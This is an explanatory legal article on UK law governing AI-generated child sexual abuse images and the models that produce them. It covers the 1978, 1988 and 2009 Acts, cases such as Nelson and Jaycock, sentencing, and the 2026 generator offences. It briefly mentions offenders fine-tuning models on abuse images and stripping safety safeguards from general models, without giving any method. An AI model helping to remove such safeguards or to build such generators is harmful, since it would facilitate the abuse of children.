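# UK criminal law on AI-generated child sexual abuse images and the models that make them

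## Which AI-generated images are illegal

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the everyday name for sexual images of children, which are illegal to make, share or keep anywhere in the United Kingdom. In England and Wales the ban has covered realistic computer-made images since 1995, long before software could produce a convincing picture from a typed description. An image-generating model does this after learning from a huge number of existing pictures. A fine-tuned model is a general AI model that someone has trained further on chosen examples so that it produces a particular kind of output. The older statutes use neither term. Whether an image is illegal depends on how it looks, what it shows and, sometimes, what its maker derived it from. Parliament first made certain models illegal in their own right in 2026.

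The law differs slightly between the UK's three criminal jurisdictions. England and Wales share the Protection of Children Act 1978 and the Criminal Justice Act 1988, and Northern Ireland has close copies of both in two Orders of 1978 and 1988. In Scotland, the Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982 likewise covers photographs and images that look like photographs. The main difference concerns drawings and cartoons. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it a crime to possess some of these in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but the offence does not extend to Scotland.

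### Photographs and images that look like them

Section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to take an indecent photograph of a child, to let someone else take one, or to make an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child. It is also an offence to distribute or show such an image, to possess one with a view to distributing or showing it, or to publish an advertisement for one. A prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which in practice a Crown Prosecutor can give.

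As enacted in 1978, the offence covered taking photographs but not faking them. The Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 added the verb "make" and the word "pseudo-photograph", with effect from 3 February 1995. Section 7 of the 1978 Act defines a pseudo-photograph as any image, made by computer graphics or otherwise, "which appears to be a photograph". A child is a person under 18. An invented person has no date of birth, so the test for a pseudo-photograph is the impression it conveys. It counts as an image of a child if it gives the impression that the person shown is a child, or if that is the predominant impression even though some of the physical characteristics are an adult's.

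No statute defines "indecent". The jury decides whether an image is indecent by an objective standard, as the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) explains in *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, its guidance for prosecutors. The jury may consider the child's age, but not the photographer's motive.

Parliament widened the definition of a photograph again in 2008. It now includes a tracing "or other image" derived from all or part of a photograph or pseudo-photograph. Such an image does not have to look like a photograph.

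Simple possession is a separate offence under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988. At first, only magistrates' courts tried it, and they could not imprison offenders until the 1994 Act. The maximum sentence is now five years. The prosecution must prove that the defendant had custody or control of the image, could access it, and knew that he possessed it. It need not prove that he knew the image was indecent, but a defendant has a defence if he never saw the image and had no cause to suspect it was indecent.

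### How the courts read "make" and "appears to be a photograph"

Jonathan Bowden, a schoolteacher, downloaded indecent photographs of boys for his own use and printed some of them. His counsel argued that Parliament had added "make" to catch people who compose fake images, and that a man who copies an existing picture creates nothing. The Court of Appeal in *R v Bowden* (1999) disagreed. It gave the word its dictionary meaning, "to cause to exist; to produce by action, to bring about", and held that downloading or printing an image fits it, because the Act is concerned with the spread of images as well as their first creation. (It also replaced Bowden's prison sentence with a conditional discharge.)

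Three years later, in *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the same court went further and held that calling up an indecent image from a web page onto a screen counts as making it, even if the image stays there for only a second and the viewer never means to save it. The act must be deliberate, and the person must know that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. Someone who opens an unsolicited attachment with no idea what it contains therefore commits no offence.

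A person who generates an image with AI "makes" it even on the narrow reading that Bowden's counsel proposed, so a conviction does not depend on the courts' broader reading. The broader reading matters for people who open or download an image that someone else generated. The knowledge requirement should also protect a user who asks a model for something innocent and gets something illegal, although the reported cases concern downloads, not prompts.

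A defendant charged with making an image cannot plead a "legitimate reason". Smith's counsel complained of this, but the court did not find Parliament's choice absurd. So a researcher who deliberately got a model to produce an illegal image, only to test whether it could, would have had no general defence.

The leading case on "appears to be a photograph" is *Goodland v DPP* (2000). The defendant had taped part of a photograph of a naked woman to a photograph of a clothed girl of about ten, so that it folded over her like a flap. The Divisional Court allowed his appeal because two pieces of paper taped together do not look like a photograph. According to the law firm Swan Turton, in *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo-photograph*, a photocopy of the same item might have qualified, even though nobody would have taken it for a genuine picture. If that is right, an image must look like a photograph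 but need not fool anyone, so an AI image with a visible flaw in the hands or background is still a pseudo-photograph. The CPS tells prosecutors to ask whether the image would look like a photograph if printed.

### Drawings, cartoons and other prohibited images

Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, in force since April 2010, covers the remaining images. It bans possessing a "prohibited image" of a child, and an image must meet three tests to count as prohibited.

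The image must be pornographic, meaning that one must reasonably assume it was made solely or mainly for sexual arousal. An image that is part of a longer story may not meet this test if the story as a whole is not pornographic.

The image must also either focus solely or principally on a child's genital or anal region, or portray one of a list of sexual acts that involve a child or take place in a child's presence.

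Finally, the image must be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". The CPS reads these words as setting a single standard, obscenity, with "grossly offensive" and "disgusting" as examples. Obscenity is a much higher standard than indecency.

The child can be imaginary, and the predominant-impression rule applies as it does to pseudo-photographs. The offence excludes indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs, which the earlier Acts cover.

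Section 63 exempts "excluded images", which are images in a recording of all or part of a video work that holds a classification certificate. The explanatory notes to the 2009 Act give the example of a film that the British Board of Film Classification has passed. Its owner commits no offence by possessing it, whatever a single frame might look like in isolation. The exemption no longer applies if someone extracts a scene or a still, apparently for sexual arousal.

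Section 62 covers only possession of a prohibited image, and there is no matching offence of making one. However, a person who makes such an image and keeps it possesses it, and publishing one may breach the Obscene Publications Act 1959.

| | 1978 Act, section 1 | 1988 Act, section 160 | 2009 Act, section 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Taking, making, sharing, possessing in order to share, advertising | Possession | Possession |
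| Maximum sentence | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Main defences | For sharing, or possessing in order to share: legitimate reason; had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect it. For making: narrow defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom | Legitimate reason; had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect it; unsolicited and not kept for an unreasonable time | The same three as section 160 |
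| Territory | England and Wales (similar law in Northern Ireland and Scotland) | England and Wales (similar law in Northern Ireland and Scotland) | England, Wales and Northern Ireland |

The two older offences also have a defence if the child in the image is 16 or 17, consented, and is the defendant's spouse or civil partner. The courts of England and Wales can try cross-border cases that have a substantial connection to the jurisdiction, which usually means that the suspect or the child is there. Downloading an image in Leeds from a server in another country is enough.

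Prosecutors now rarely use section 160. The CPS uses it for clear cases, such as printed pictures or a labelled folder, and otherwise prefers to charge "making", which covers more conduct and carries twice the maximum sentence.

### Five images

An indecent photorealistic image of a child who has never existed is clearly illegal. It is a pseudo-photograph, so generating it is an offence under section 1 and possessing it is an offence under section 160. The image must be indecent, but it need not show a sexual act. The Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also describes AI images as most likely to be pseudo-photographs. The prosecution does not have to show that the child is invented, because the same offences cover real photographs, which offenders can disguise as AI images.

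An image that combines a real child's face with an adult's body is also a pseudo-photograph if it looks like a photograph and the predominant impression is of a child. The appellant in *R v Jaycock* (2024) had made such images from ordinary photographs of children and pornographic pictures of women. He appealed only against his sentence, according to *Matthew Ness appears in key judgment in R v Jaycock* (5SAH, 2024). The law is less certain when the body is so plainly an adult's that a jury might think the image shows a woman. Crude composites were also doubtful because of *Goodland*. The 2008 amendment may have resolved that doubt, since an image derived from a combination of photographs now counts even if it does not look like a photograph.

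An obvious cartoon falls under section 62 if it meets all three tests. A drawing that is merely indecent is lawful to possess. But if software redraws an indecent photograph of a child in a comic-book style, the result is "derived from" a photograph, so the 1978 Act and its ten-year maximum apply. It seems a stretch for a prosecutor to argue that everything a model draws derives from the photographs in its training data, because the words "the whole or part of a photograph" fit a converted picture far better than they fit whatever a model retains from millions of photographs. The argument looks untested.

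The law is most uncertain about stylised 3D renders, which were at the centre of the case against Hugh Nelson, covered in the next section. Some renders pass for photographs and some look like video-game characters, and there is no sharp boundary between the two. If a render passes for a photograph, the test is indecency, and making it is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. Otherwise the test is obscenity, only possession is a crime and the maximum is three years. Because section 62 excludes pseudo-photographs, a defendant facing the lesser charge could argue that his image is too lifelike for it. The CPS warns prosecutors to take care when choosing between the two charges.

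Some figures have mixed features, such as a childlike face and proportions with an adult's chest. Both regimes judge these by the predominant impression, which the jury must form without expert evidence on age because such evidence is inadmissible. Two juries could reasonably disagree about the same picture. A newer offence leaves less room for argument. According to the Ministry of Justice's guidance *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), since 6 November 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess or publish realistic pornography of sexual activity between at least two people where a reasonable person would think that one of them is, or is pretending to be, under 16. The maximum sentence is three years for possession and five for publication. Such an image can therefore be illegal even if a jury would consider the figure an adult, provided the image presents her as 15. This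 offence does not cover images of a figure alone or of one posing as a 17-year-old.

### Should an image of nobody be a crime?

The case for banning a photograph of abuse is that it records a crime against a child and each copy adds to the harm. A picture of an invented child records no such crime, so UK ministers rely on other reasons, mainly that these images exploit the likeness of real victims, help offenders to groom children, normalise abuse and make it harder to find children who need rescue. American courts have tested all of these arguments, because the difference between a real child and an invented one is a constitutional matter in the United States.

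The US Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the state may not punish a person for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it made an exception for images of real children, reasoning that Ohio was trying to protect victims, not control people's thoughts. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) it struck down a ban on realistic "virtual" images made without real children, which applied even if the images were not obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with a law limited to obscene images. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that prosecutors could not use even that law against a man who kept obscene AI images of invented children at home.

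The ruling is narrow. Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images, and of sending them to a minor. American prosecutors can also bring charges over drawings when the case involves more than private possession. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, March 2026) asks the US Supreme Court to hear the appeal of Eddie Seaton, whose conviction under the same statute rests on a hand-drawn cartoon.

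The argument from likeness is sound for images that resemble real children, but it doesn't apply to images of a child who resembles no one. The Home Office reports that AI images often show children whom the offender knows, or the victims of earlier abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK charity that finds such images online and has them removed, found one web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. American law largely accepts the argument for identifiable children. The judges in *Free Speech Coalition* set aside doctored pictures of such children as a different problem, closer to real abuse images.

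Abusers do use these images for grooming, and the Seventh Circuit accepted that they show obscene pictures to children. The US Supreme Court held in 2002 that a government cannot ban material for adults because some adult might show it to a child, though it can punish an adult who does. A defender of the British approach would reply that by then the child has already seen it, and that a ban on possession lets the police act earlier. That is reasonable, but the same argument would justify banning much adult pornography, which offenders also use for grooming.

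The normalisation argument has the weakest evidence. In the opinion, which LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces in full, the judges briefly surveyed the research and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9 per cent of people sentenced for possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. That figure covers only people the police caught, and it cannot show the direction of causation. The Commission's 2012 report concluded that most research did not find that viewing such material causes sexual offending in the absence of other risk factors. The Supreme Court had left the government room to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection", but in *Anderegg* the government mostly repeated its brief from the earlier case.

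Of the arguments for banning these images, AI has most strengthened the one about identifying victims. The IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos across 2024 and 2025, and the Home Office cites 3,443 abuse videos in 2025. The Home Office gives the rise as 26,385 per cent, which implies only about 13 videos the year before, so the count is more informative than the percentage. Investigators who find a lifelike generated image may spend time looking for a child who does not exist. In 2002 the US Supreme Court would not let the government suppress lawful speech to make unlawful speech easier to prosecute, though Justice Thomas warned that technology might one day change the answer. Two of the three *Anderegg* judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for new guidance. British prosecutors do not have to prove that the child is real, so in Britain the remaining problem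 is the investigators' time. That is a strong reason to ban photorealistic images, but it does not justify banning cartoons.

In 2002 the US government also argued that virtual images sustain the market for real ones. The court found this implausible because few people would risk prison by abusing a child if fakes were just as good. That reasoning assumed that fakes could be made without abusing children. The Home Office describes offenders who train models on large collections of abuse images and sell the results, and those fakes do depend on real abuse images. This is probably the best new argument since 2002, though it applies only to models trained on such images.

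In the United States, Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that AI-generated material at this scale at least warrants a fresh look at the reasons behind the Supreme Court's 2002 ruling, and Calvert (2026) calls on the court to clarify the law in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*. The question hardly comes up in that form in Britain because, as Gullon-Scott (2026) points out in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, the constitutional structure behind *Anderegg* has no real counterpart here. A British defendant can invoke the rights to private life and free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights, but both are qualified, and in *R v John Smethurst* (2001) the Court of Appeal held that the offence of making indecent photographs is compatible with them.

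It did so because children need protection from exploitation, a reason that applies less obviously to drawings. Academic critics have concentrated on section 62 for much the same reason. Antoniou (2013), in *Possession of prohibited images of children*, considered a proposal to widen the offence and concluded that it was already broad and that Parliament should limit it instead. *Freedom of Expression in Cyberspace and the Coroner's and Justice Act 2009* warns more generally that people accept such laws without question because they are sure the laws will never apply to them, and that a law nobody challenges can go too far. Supporters can point to the obscenity test, the exclusion for classified films and the need for the Director of Public Prosecutions to consent. These safeguards keep most drawings out of court, but an obvious cartoon of an invented child has no victim, so the case for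 criminalising it still rests on the argument that such images could be used for grooming or could normalise abuse.

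## The Hugh Nelson case and other prosecutions

Hugh Nelson, 27, made abuse images to order. He had a master's degree in graphics and no criminal record, and lived with his family in Egerton, near Bolton. Customers sent him ordinary photographs of children, and he used AI tools and a 3D character generator to turn them into images of sexual and physical abuse. Carroll (2024), in *Paedophile Hugh Nelson who made AI child abuse images from real pictures*, reports that he charged £80 for a new "character" and £10 for each image of it. He told the police, "A lot of my characters were commissioned by their dads, uncles, family friends." By his own account he made about £5,000 in 18 months, and he gave other images away.

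### From an undercover chat to 16 charges

In May 2023 an undercover officer began talking to Nelson, who ran a paedophile chatroom. The officer was working on Operation Influence, an investigation into the use of AI in child sexual exploitation, according to Exchange Chambers' *“Landmark” prosecution for David Toal* (2024). Nelson mistook the officer for another customer, told him about the commissions and sent him some images. Police arrested Nelson in June, and on 3 July he pleaded guilty to five charges, all relating to images.

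His devices held evidence of worse. On three occasions he had sent messages to three different people, intending to encourage them to rape children under 13. Prosecutors added 11 charges in February 2024, and he admitted those in August. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed* lists all 16:

| Offence | Counts | Guilty plea |
|---|---|---|
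| Distributing indecent photographs of children | 7 | Four in July 2023, three in August 2024 |
| Making indecent photographs of children | 3 | August 2024 |
| Possessing prohibited images of children | 1 | August 2024 |
| Publishing an obscene article | 1 | July 2023 |
| Intentionally encouraging or assisting the rape of a child under 13 | 3 | August 2024 |
| Attempting to cause a child under 16 to engage in sexual activity | 1 | August 2024 |

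Twelve of the counts concern images. The other four concern what Nelson tried to get people to do, and he could have committed those offences without making any images.

On 28 October 2024 Judge Martin Walsh, at Bolton Crown Court, sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison and a further six on licence. The BBC's *Man who made 'depraved' child images with AI jailed* counts the six years within the 18, but the CPS, which brought the case, adds them to the 18. A court can extend the licence only if it considers the offender dangerous.

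Neither the CPS nor the press reports break down the 18 years by count, but the maximum sentences are a fair guide to how much each offence contributed. Making or distributing indecent images carries up to ten years. Encouraging the rape of a child under 13 carries up to life, as the rape itself does. The judge could have imposed consecutive sentences for several image offences, but the total has to be proportionate. The messages encouraging rape therefore probably account for most of the 18 years, so that figure does not show the usual sentence for making AI images.

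According to ITV News' *'Dangerous and depraved' man who used AI to create images of child* (2024), the judge said it was "impossible to know" whether anyone had raped a child because of the encouragement in Nelson's messages, and did not sentence Nelson on the basis that anyone had. The court had no evidence that any child had been physically assaulted. By pleading guilty, however, Nelson admitted that he had intended to encourage or assist rape.

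Police called the case a landmark. Other British offenders had already gone to prison for AI images, but Carroll writes that this case was new because detectives could link the generated images to real children. The children in the photographs customers had sent were in France, Italy and the United States, and police there made further arrests. Business Manchester's *Man who made AI child abuse images jailed for 18 years* (2024) adds that detectives found other children at risk through Nelson's online contacts.

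The case is less useful as a legal precedent. Nelson pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether a 3D render "appears to be a photograph". He was charged under three laws, covering indecent photographs, prohibited images and obscene articles. Some of his renders may have counted as indecent photographs simply because he had derived them from real photographs.

### How judges sentence image offences

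The Sentencing Council's guideline for England and Wales asks a judge to establish what the worst images show and what the offender did with them. The law firm JD Spicer Zeb summarises the categories. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism. Category B covers non-penetrative sexual activity, and category C covers all other indecent images. The offender's role is possession, distribution or production. These are the starting points, which a judge then adjusts:

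| | Possession | Distribution | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
| Category B | 26 weeks | 1 year | 2 years |
| Category C | Community order | 13 weeks | 18 months |

The name of the charge does not determine the offender's role at sentencing. Downloading an image counts as "making" it for a conviction, but courts sentence it only as possession. Production generally means creating the original image.

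The guideline has no separate scale for AI images, so judges have to fit them into this one. The nearest authority is *R v Jaycock* (2024), about the man who put children's faces on pornographic pictures of women. In *R v Norval* (2015), the Court of Appeal had treated such composites as possession, because the offender had assembled them from existing pictures. In *R v Bateman* (2020), unaware of *Norval*, it treated them as production. The court preferred *Bateman* in *Jaycock*, because pasting a child's face onto a sexually explicit picture creates a new indecent image and is therefore generally production. 5SAH explains that a judge should still consider a lower sentence within the production range, because faking an image does less harm than photographing real abuse.

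Jaycock, for example, had eight images in category A, two in B and one in C, according to the Public Defender Service's *Sentencing*. He received three years and four months for the category A images and a consecutive six months for the rest, three years and ten months in total. The starting point for producing category A images is six years, with a range of four to nine. The judge may have taken a year off that and then a third off for an early guilty plea, since three years and four months is two-thirds of five years. If the court had treated the eight images as possession, the starting point would have been one year, and the same reduction for a plea would have left eight months.

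The gap produces some odd results. Jaycock went to prison over 11 composites for more than twice as long as the 20 months given to Nilesh Goutam, who had more than 15,000 indecent images. Goutam's images included 4,005 in category A, and some showed the rape of children as young as three. The judge started from two and a half years for category A, took off a third for his guilty plea and ordered the sentences for his other offences to run concurrently. In February 2026, the Court of Appeal in *R v Nilesh Goutam* (2026) suspended the sentence because he was remorseful and had begun courses to change his behaviour.

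The difference can be defended, since Jaycock had created new sexual images of real children, whereas Goutam had collected recordings that already existed. But collectors also sustain demand for the abuse of children, as the court in *Goutam* stressed. The production scale also seems to have been written for people who photograph abuse, and the reduction in *Jaycock* only partly corrects for that.

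*Jaycock* also leaves open how to sentence someone who generates an image of an invented child. Typing a description into a model creates a new image, so production is the natural label. But part of what made Jaycock's offences serious was that he had exploited pictures of real children. That factor is absent when the child is invented, so a larger reduction would be logical. Judges will also have to decide how much weight to give the number of images. A large number normally makes a sentence longer, but a thousand generated images may reflect an evening's work, and the IWF's chief technical officer, Dan Sexton, told Carroll that offenders generate images until their hard drives are full.

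### Blackmail, and orders that ban AI tools

Neil Darlington used AI to turn pictures of clothed girls into sexually explicit images, then threatened to send them to the girls' families and friends unless the girls sent him explicit images of themselves. Two of his targets, who he believed were 11 and 14, were police decoys. According to Heart's *Paedophile who used AI in attempt to blackmail children has 'lenient' punishment*, he admitted ten offences, including blackmail and making indecent images of children, and Stoke Crown Court jailed him for a year in June 2024. The Solicitor General referred the sentence to the Court of Appeal, which raised it to three years.

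Courts can also use a sexual harm prevention order to ban an offender from doing specified things after sentence. Breaking the order is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. Nelson is under a sexual harm prevention order with no end date. In February 2024 magistrates in Poole used such an order to bar Anthony Dover, who had made more than 1,000 indecent images of children, from using AI generation tools for five years without police permission. It was apparently the first British order of its kind.

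A ban like Dover's was easier to define in 2024, when an image generator was usually a separate program or website. AI now comes built into phones, search engines and office software, so an offender could break a broadly worded ban by accident. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2011 that a blanket ban on using the internet goes too far, and a ban on all AI could soon face the same objection. An order against generating or altering images of people would be easier to defend, and probably easier for the police to check.

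### Counting offenders and counting images

Conviction figures by offence do not show how many people British courts have convicted over AI images. The offence of making indecent images of children covers what Nelson, Jaycock and Darlington did, but it also covers downloading a decades-old indecent photograph of a child. Separating the AI cases would mean going through case files or relying on news reports, which miss any hearing that no reporter attended.

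The Internet Watch Foundation counts images and videos rather than prosecutions. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 8,029 realistic AI images and videos, 14 per cent more than in 2024. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, notes that 65 per cent of the 3,443 videos among them fell into category A, compared with 43 per cent of videos not made with AI.

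*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top Entire* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40 per cent increase in the title compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was nearly three times the 2025 rate.

Almost all of the roughly 7,000 items from 2024 were still images, which implies that AI stills fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply. The number of reports containing AI material rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can lead to a single picture or to hundreds, so a few large finds can change a year's total.

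All these figures count what the charity's analysts found online, recognised as AI and judged illegal under British law. The person who made an image could be anywhere in the world, and one person can make thousands. The figures mostly exclude images that stay on a private device or in an encrypted chatroom like Nelson's, and fakes that analysts mistake for photographs. As early as 2024, one analyst told Carroll that even trained staff would struggle to tell the difference. The totals therefore cannot serve as estimates of crime in the UK.

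Report Remove is a service that helps British children get sexual images of themselves blocked online. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, it received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was a fake, against 397 in the whole of 2025. The children are in Britain, but some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software, and the people who made them may live abroad.

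### What prosecutors could not charge

All of these convictions depended on images or on messages to other people. If the police had found only Nelson's software, they could not have charged him with possessing it. That is sensible for a general tool that artists use, but they also could not have charged someone with possessing a model fine-tuned solely to produce abuse images.

The 1978 Act covers stored data "capable of conversion into" an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph. A prosecutor could have argued that this describes such a model. The argument looks weak, because the words fit an image file, which converts into one particular picture, whereas a model contains no particular picture until somebody asks for one. Supplying a model was a little easier to prosecute, because a supplier who intended the recipient to make illegal images could be charged with encouraging or assisting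 that crime, under the same legislation as Nelson's most serious counts. The law did not cover someone who kept the model to himself and generated nothing.

The law had a similar gap for written instructions. Since 2015 it has been a crime to possess a paedophile manual, meaning any item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. Parliament's definition of abuse included offences involving indecent photographs but expressly excluded pseudo-photographs. A person could therefore lawfully keep a guide to making AI images even where making the images was a crime. Parliament addressed both this gap and the one for models in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

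## The 2026 offences: AI models, guides and websites

In February 2025 the British government announced that it would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to produce CSAM. It put the offence into the Crime and Policing Bill, which reached the House of Commons on 25 February, according to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025). Over the next 14 months ministers reworded the clause and extended it from England and Wales to Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which also covers guides to making CSAM with AI and people who help to run websites for abusers. None of these offences came into force on Royal Assent, and at least some are still not in force.

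### What counts as a CSA image-generator

Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds sections 46A to 46C to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which applies in England and Wales. Under section 46A it is an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ...". The Act calls a thing made or adapted for that use a CSA image-generator, and it is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply one. CSA images are indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children and, except in Scotland, prohibited images such as obscene cartoons.

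A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the word covers a model file, an app, or a website that makes pictures on request without giving the customer any software. The definition does not mention AI, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the thing has ever produced an image. If the police find only a model fine-tuned to make abuse images, they can now charge its owner, which they could not do when they arrested Hugh Nelson.

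The maximum sentence is five years, half the maximum for making a single indecent image. Although one model can produce any number of images, the offence punishes preparation, and an offender who has used the model also faces charges for what he made with it. A person convicted of the model offence must register with the police as a sex offender only if sentenced to at least 12 months. In England and Wales, the special defence for trafficking victims compelled to commit crimes does not apply to this offence.

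The treatment of cartoons is harder to justify. A person who builds a model to draw prohibited images faces up to five years in prison, while a person who possesses such an image faces up to three. Drawing the same image by hand is not in itself an offence under the 2009 Act.

### The defences and the maker's state of mind

| Defence | Making or adapting | Possessing | Supplying or offering |
|---|---|---|---|
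| Received it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time | No | Yes | No |
| Did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that it was a generator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acted for the intelligence services or for Ofcom's online safety work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The defendant has to prove any of these defences on the balance of probabilities. Courts have sometimes read "prove" in other statutes as requiring only enough evidence to raise the point, which the prosecution must then disprove, and a defendant could ask for the same reading here. A charity that tracks down these models could use the defence for preventing or investigating crime, which is not limited to the police. There is no general defence of "legitimate reason", so an academic or journalist who obtains a generator to study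 it would have to show that the work served to prevent or investigate crime, or rely on the Act's separate testing defence.

The defence of not knowing does not cover making or adapting. Someone who innocently makes a product that turns out to be a generator is still unlikely to be guilty, although a literal reading could suggest otherwise. A person who makes a thing "for use for" a purpose normally has that purpose in mind, so the prosecution would have to prove it as part of the offence, and a separate defence would be redundant. English courts also presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly ruled that out. In *Smith and Jayson* the Court of Appeal required knowledge for "making" an image, even though the 1978 Act does not mention knowledge.

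It is unclear whether the maker must want people to create CSA images or only know that they will. Suppose a programmer fine-tunes a model to a customer's order, purely for the money, knowing what the customer plans to do with it. A court would probably convict, because he made the model for that use even though someone else would be using it. That reasoning does not apply to a programmer who merely realises that a few buyers of a general product will misuse it. Section 46A has no equivalent to the wording in the Fraud Act 2006, which expressly requires a person who makes an article for fraud to know that its design suits it to fraud, or to intend someone to use it that way.

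If this reading is correct, the prosecution has to prove a maker's state of mind, whereas a possessor has to prove his own ignorance. When a generator is on its maker's computer, a prosecutor may therefore find it easier to charge him with possession, which carries the same maximum sentence as making.

### General-purpose models and their developers

An offender's misuse of an ordinary image model does not make it a CSA image-generator. The law on offensive weapons uses very similar wording and shows why. The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 covers articles "made or adapted for use for causing injury", such as a knuckleduster. It separately covers anything a person carries with the intention of injuring someone, such as a kitchen knife. Section 46A has no equivalent of this second rule. Someone who keeps an unmodified general model and plans to make CSAM with it therefore does not commit the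 generator offence, but commits a more serious offence as soon as they make an image.

The Home Office goes further in its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026*: "This offence will not criminalise AI developers." It describes the targets as offenders who optimise models specifically to make CSAM. The assurance is probably right as a prediction about companies that train general models, but the Act does not exempt developers. They are safe only if they have not made their models for the banned use. Section 46A does not contain the words "specifically", "solely" or "mainly". A developer who sells a model for adult pornography, and deliberately leaves it able to depict children because some customers will pay for that, has arguably made it for both uses. The factsheet's summary of the offence also omits making a model, the conduct most relevant to a developer.

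The offence does not cover carelessness. A company that skips safety tests, or releases a model with a known weakness, has not made the model for creating CSA images. The offence therefore gives companies no direct incentive to build safeguards.

People who strip the safeguards from a general model and publish the result fall between these cases. They have adapted a thing, but usually so that it will produce whatever a user asks for. A prosecutor would need further evidence, such as an advertisement or messages to other users, to show that CSA images were part of the purpose.

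### Likenesses, datasets and nudification apps

Offenders also fine-tune models on pictures of one child. The result may be a generator even if every picture was innocent, because the offence depends on the model's purpose, not its training data. But a parent could fine-tune a model on family photographs to illustrate a bedtime story, and the two files might be hard to tell apart. Evidence of a model's purpose would then have to come from elsewhere, such as the images the owner had made or the forum where he had found the model. When offenders share a model of a known abuse victim with each other, there is little doubt about its purpose.

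A collection of training pictures is "information in electronic form", so it can also be a generator if someone has put it together to train such a model. The definition covers it through the word "facilitating", since a dataset does not create anything by itself. The new offence mainly affects collections of lawful pictures that someone has prepared for an unlawful model. It adds little for datasets of abuse images, because possessing those images is already a crime. A large general dataset that happens to include some abuse images was not made to train such a model, but anyone who knowingly keeps the images may commit the older possession offence.

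Nudification apps turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 deals with them separately and has been in force since 29 June 2026. Police have had guidance on it since October, in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). It is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply such a tool, but not to possess one. The maximum sentence is three years. The test of purpose is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool to create fake nudes. A defendant has a defence if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to stop people using it on someone who had not consented.

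Section 99 relies on a definition that covers images appearing to show an adult, so an app built for pictures of children falls under section 72. Most such apps will accept any photograph. Advertising one with pictures of schoolgirls is good evidence that the maker built it for CSA images. Without such evidence, section 99 is the easier charge, because the prosecution need not prove what the maker was thinking. Section 72 also has no reasonable-person test, which suggests that the maker's actual purpose matters there, though a difference in drafting is not always significant in so long an Act.

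### Sites that host other people's models

A site that stores models for its users does not commit the generator offence if it did not know that an upload was a generator and promptly removed or blocked it on finding out. A host that only suspected is therefore protected, whereas the ordinary defence for a supplier fails if the supplier had cause to suspect. However, courts tend to treat a person who deliberately ignores the obvious as knowing it.

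The protection covers only storage. A site that runs an uploaded model on its own computers and sends visitors the finished pictures is doing more than storing the model, so it probably could not rely on this protection. Companies that only carry internet traffic, or make temporary copies to speed it up, have a separate protection as long as they do not choose or alter the content.

If a company commits the offence, any director, manager or similar officer who consented or connived is also guilty. Connivance means, roughly, knowing what is going on and letting it continue, so an officer who was merely negligent is not liable. According to Gordons LLP's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 comes into force June 29* (2026), an organisation can also now be prosecuted for any crime that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of the job. Section 72 applies to UK nationals and UK-registered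 bodies wherever they act.

### Guides to making images

The existing offence of possessing a paedophile manual, in section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, has a maximum sentence of three years. Parliament probably left pseudo-photographs and prohibited images out of the offence because it was thinking of instructions for abusing a real child. In 2015 a pseudo-photograph was usually a composite, which an offender could make without going near a child.

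The omission mattered by 2023. In March that year, the IWF found a guide to making CSAM with a mainstream image model, which offenders were sharing widely on dark-web forums. In May it found another, on training new models with existing abuse images. The Home Office factsheet cites both guides as reasons for changing the law.

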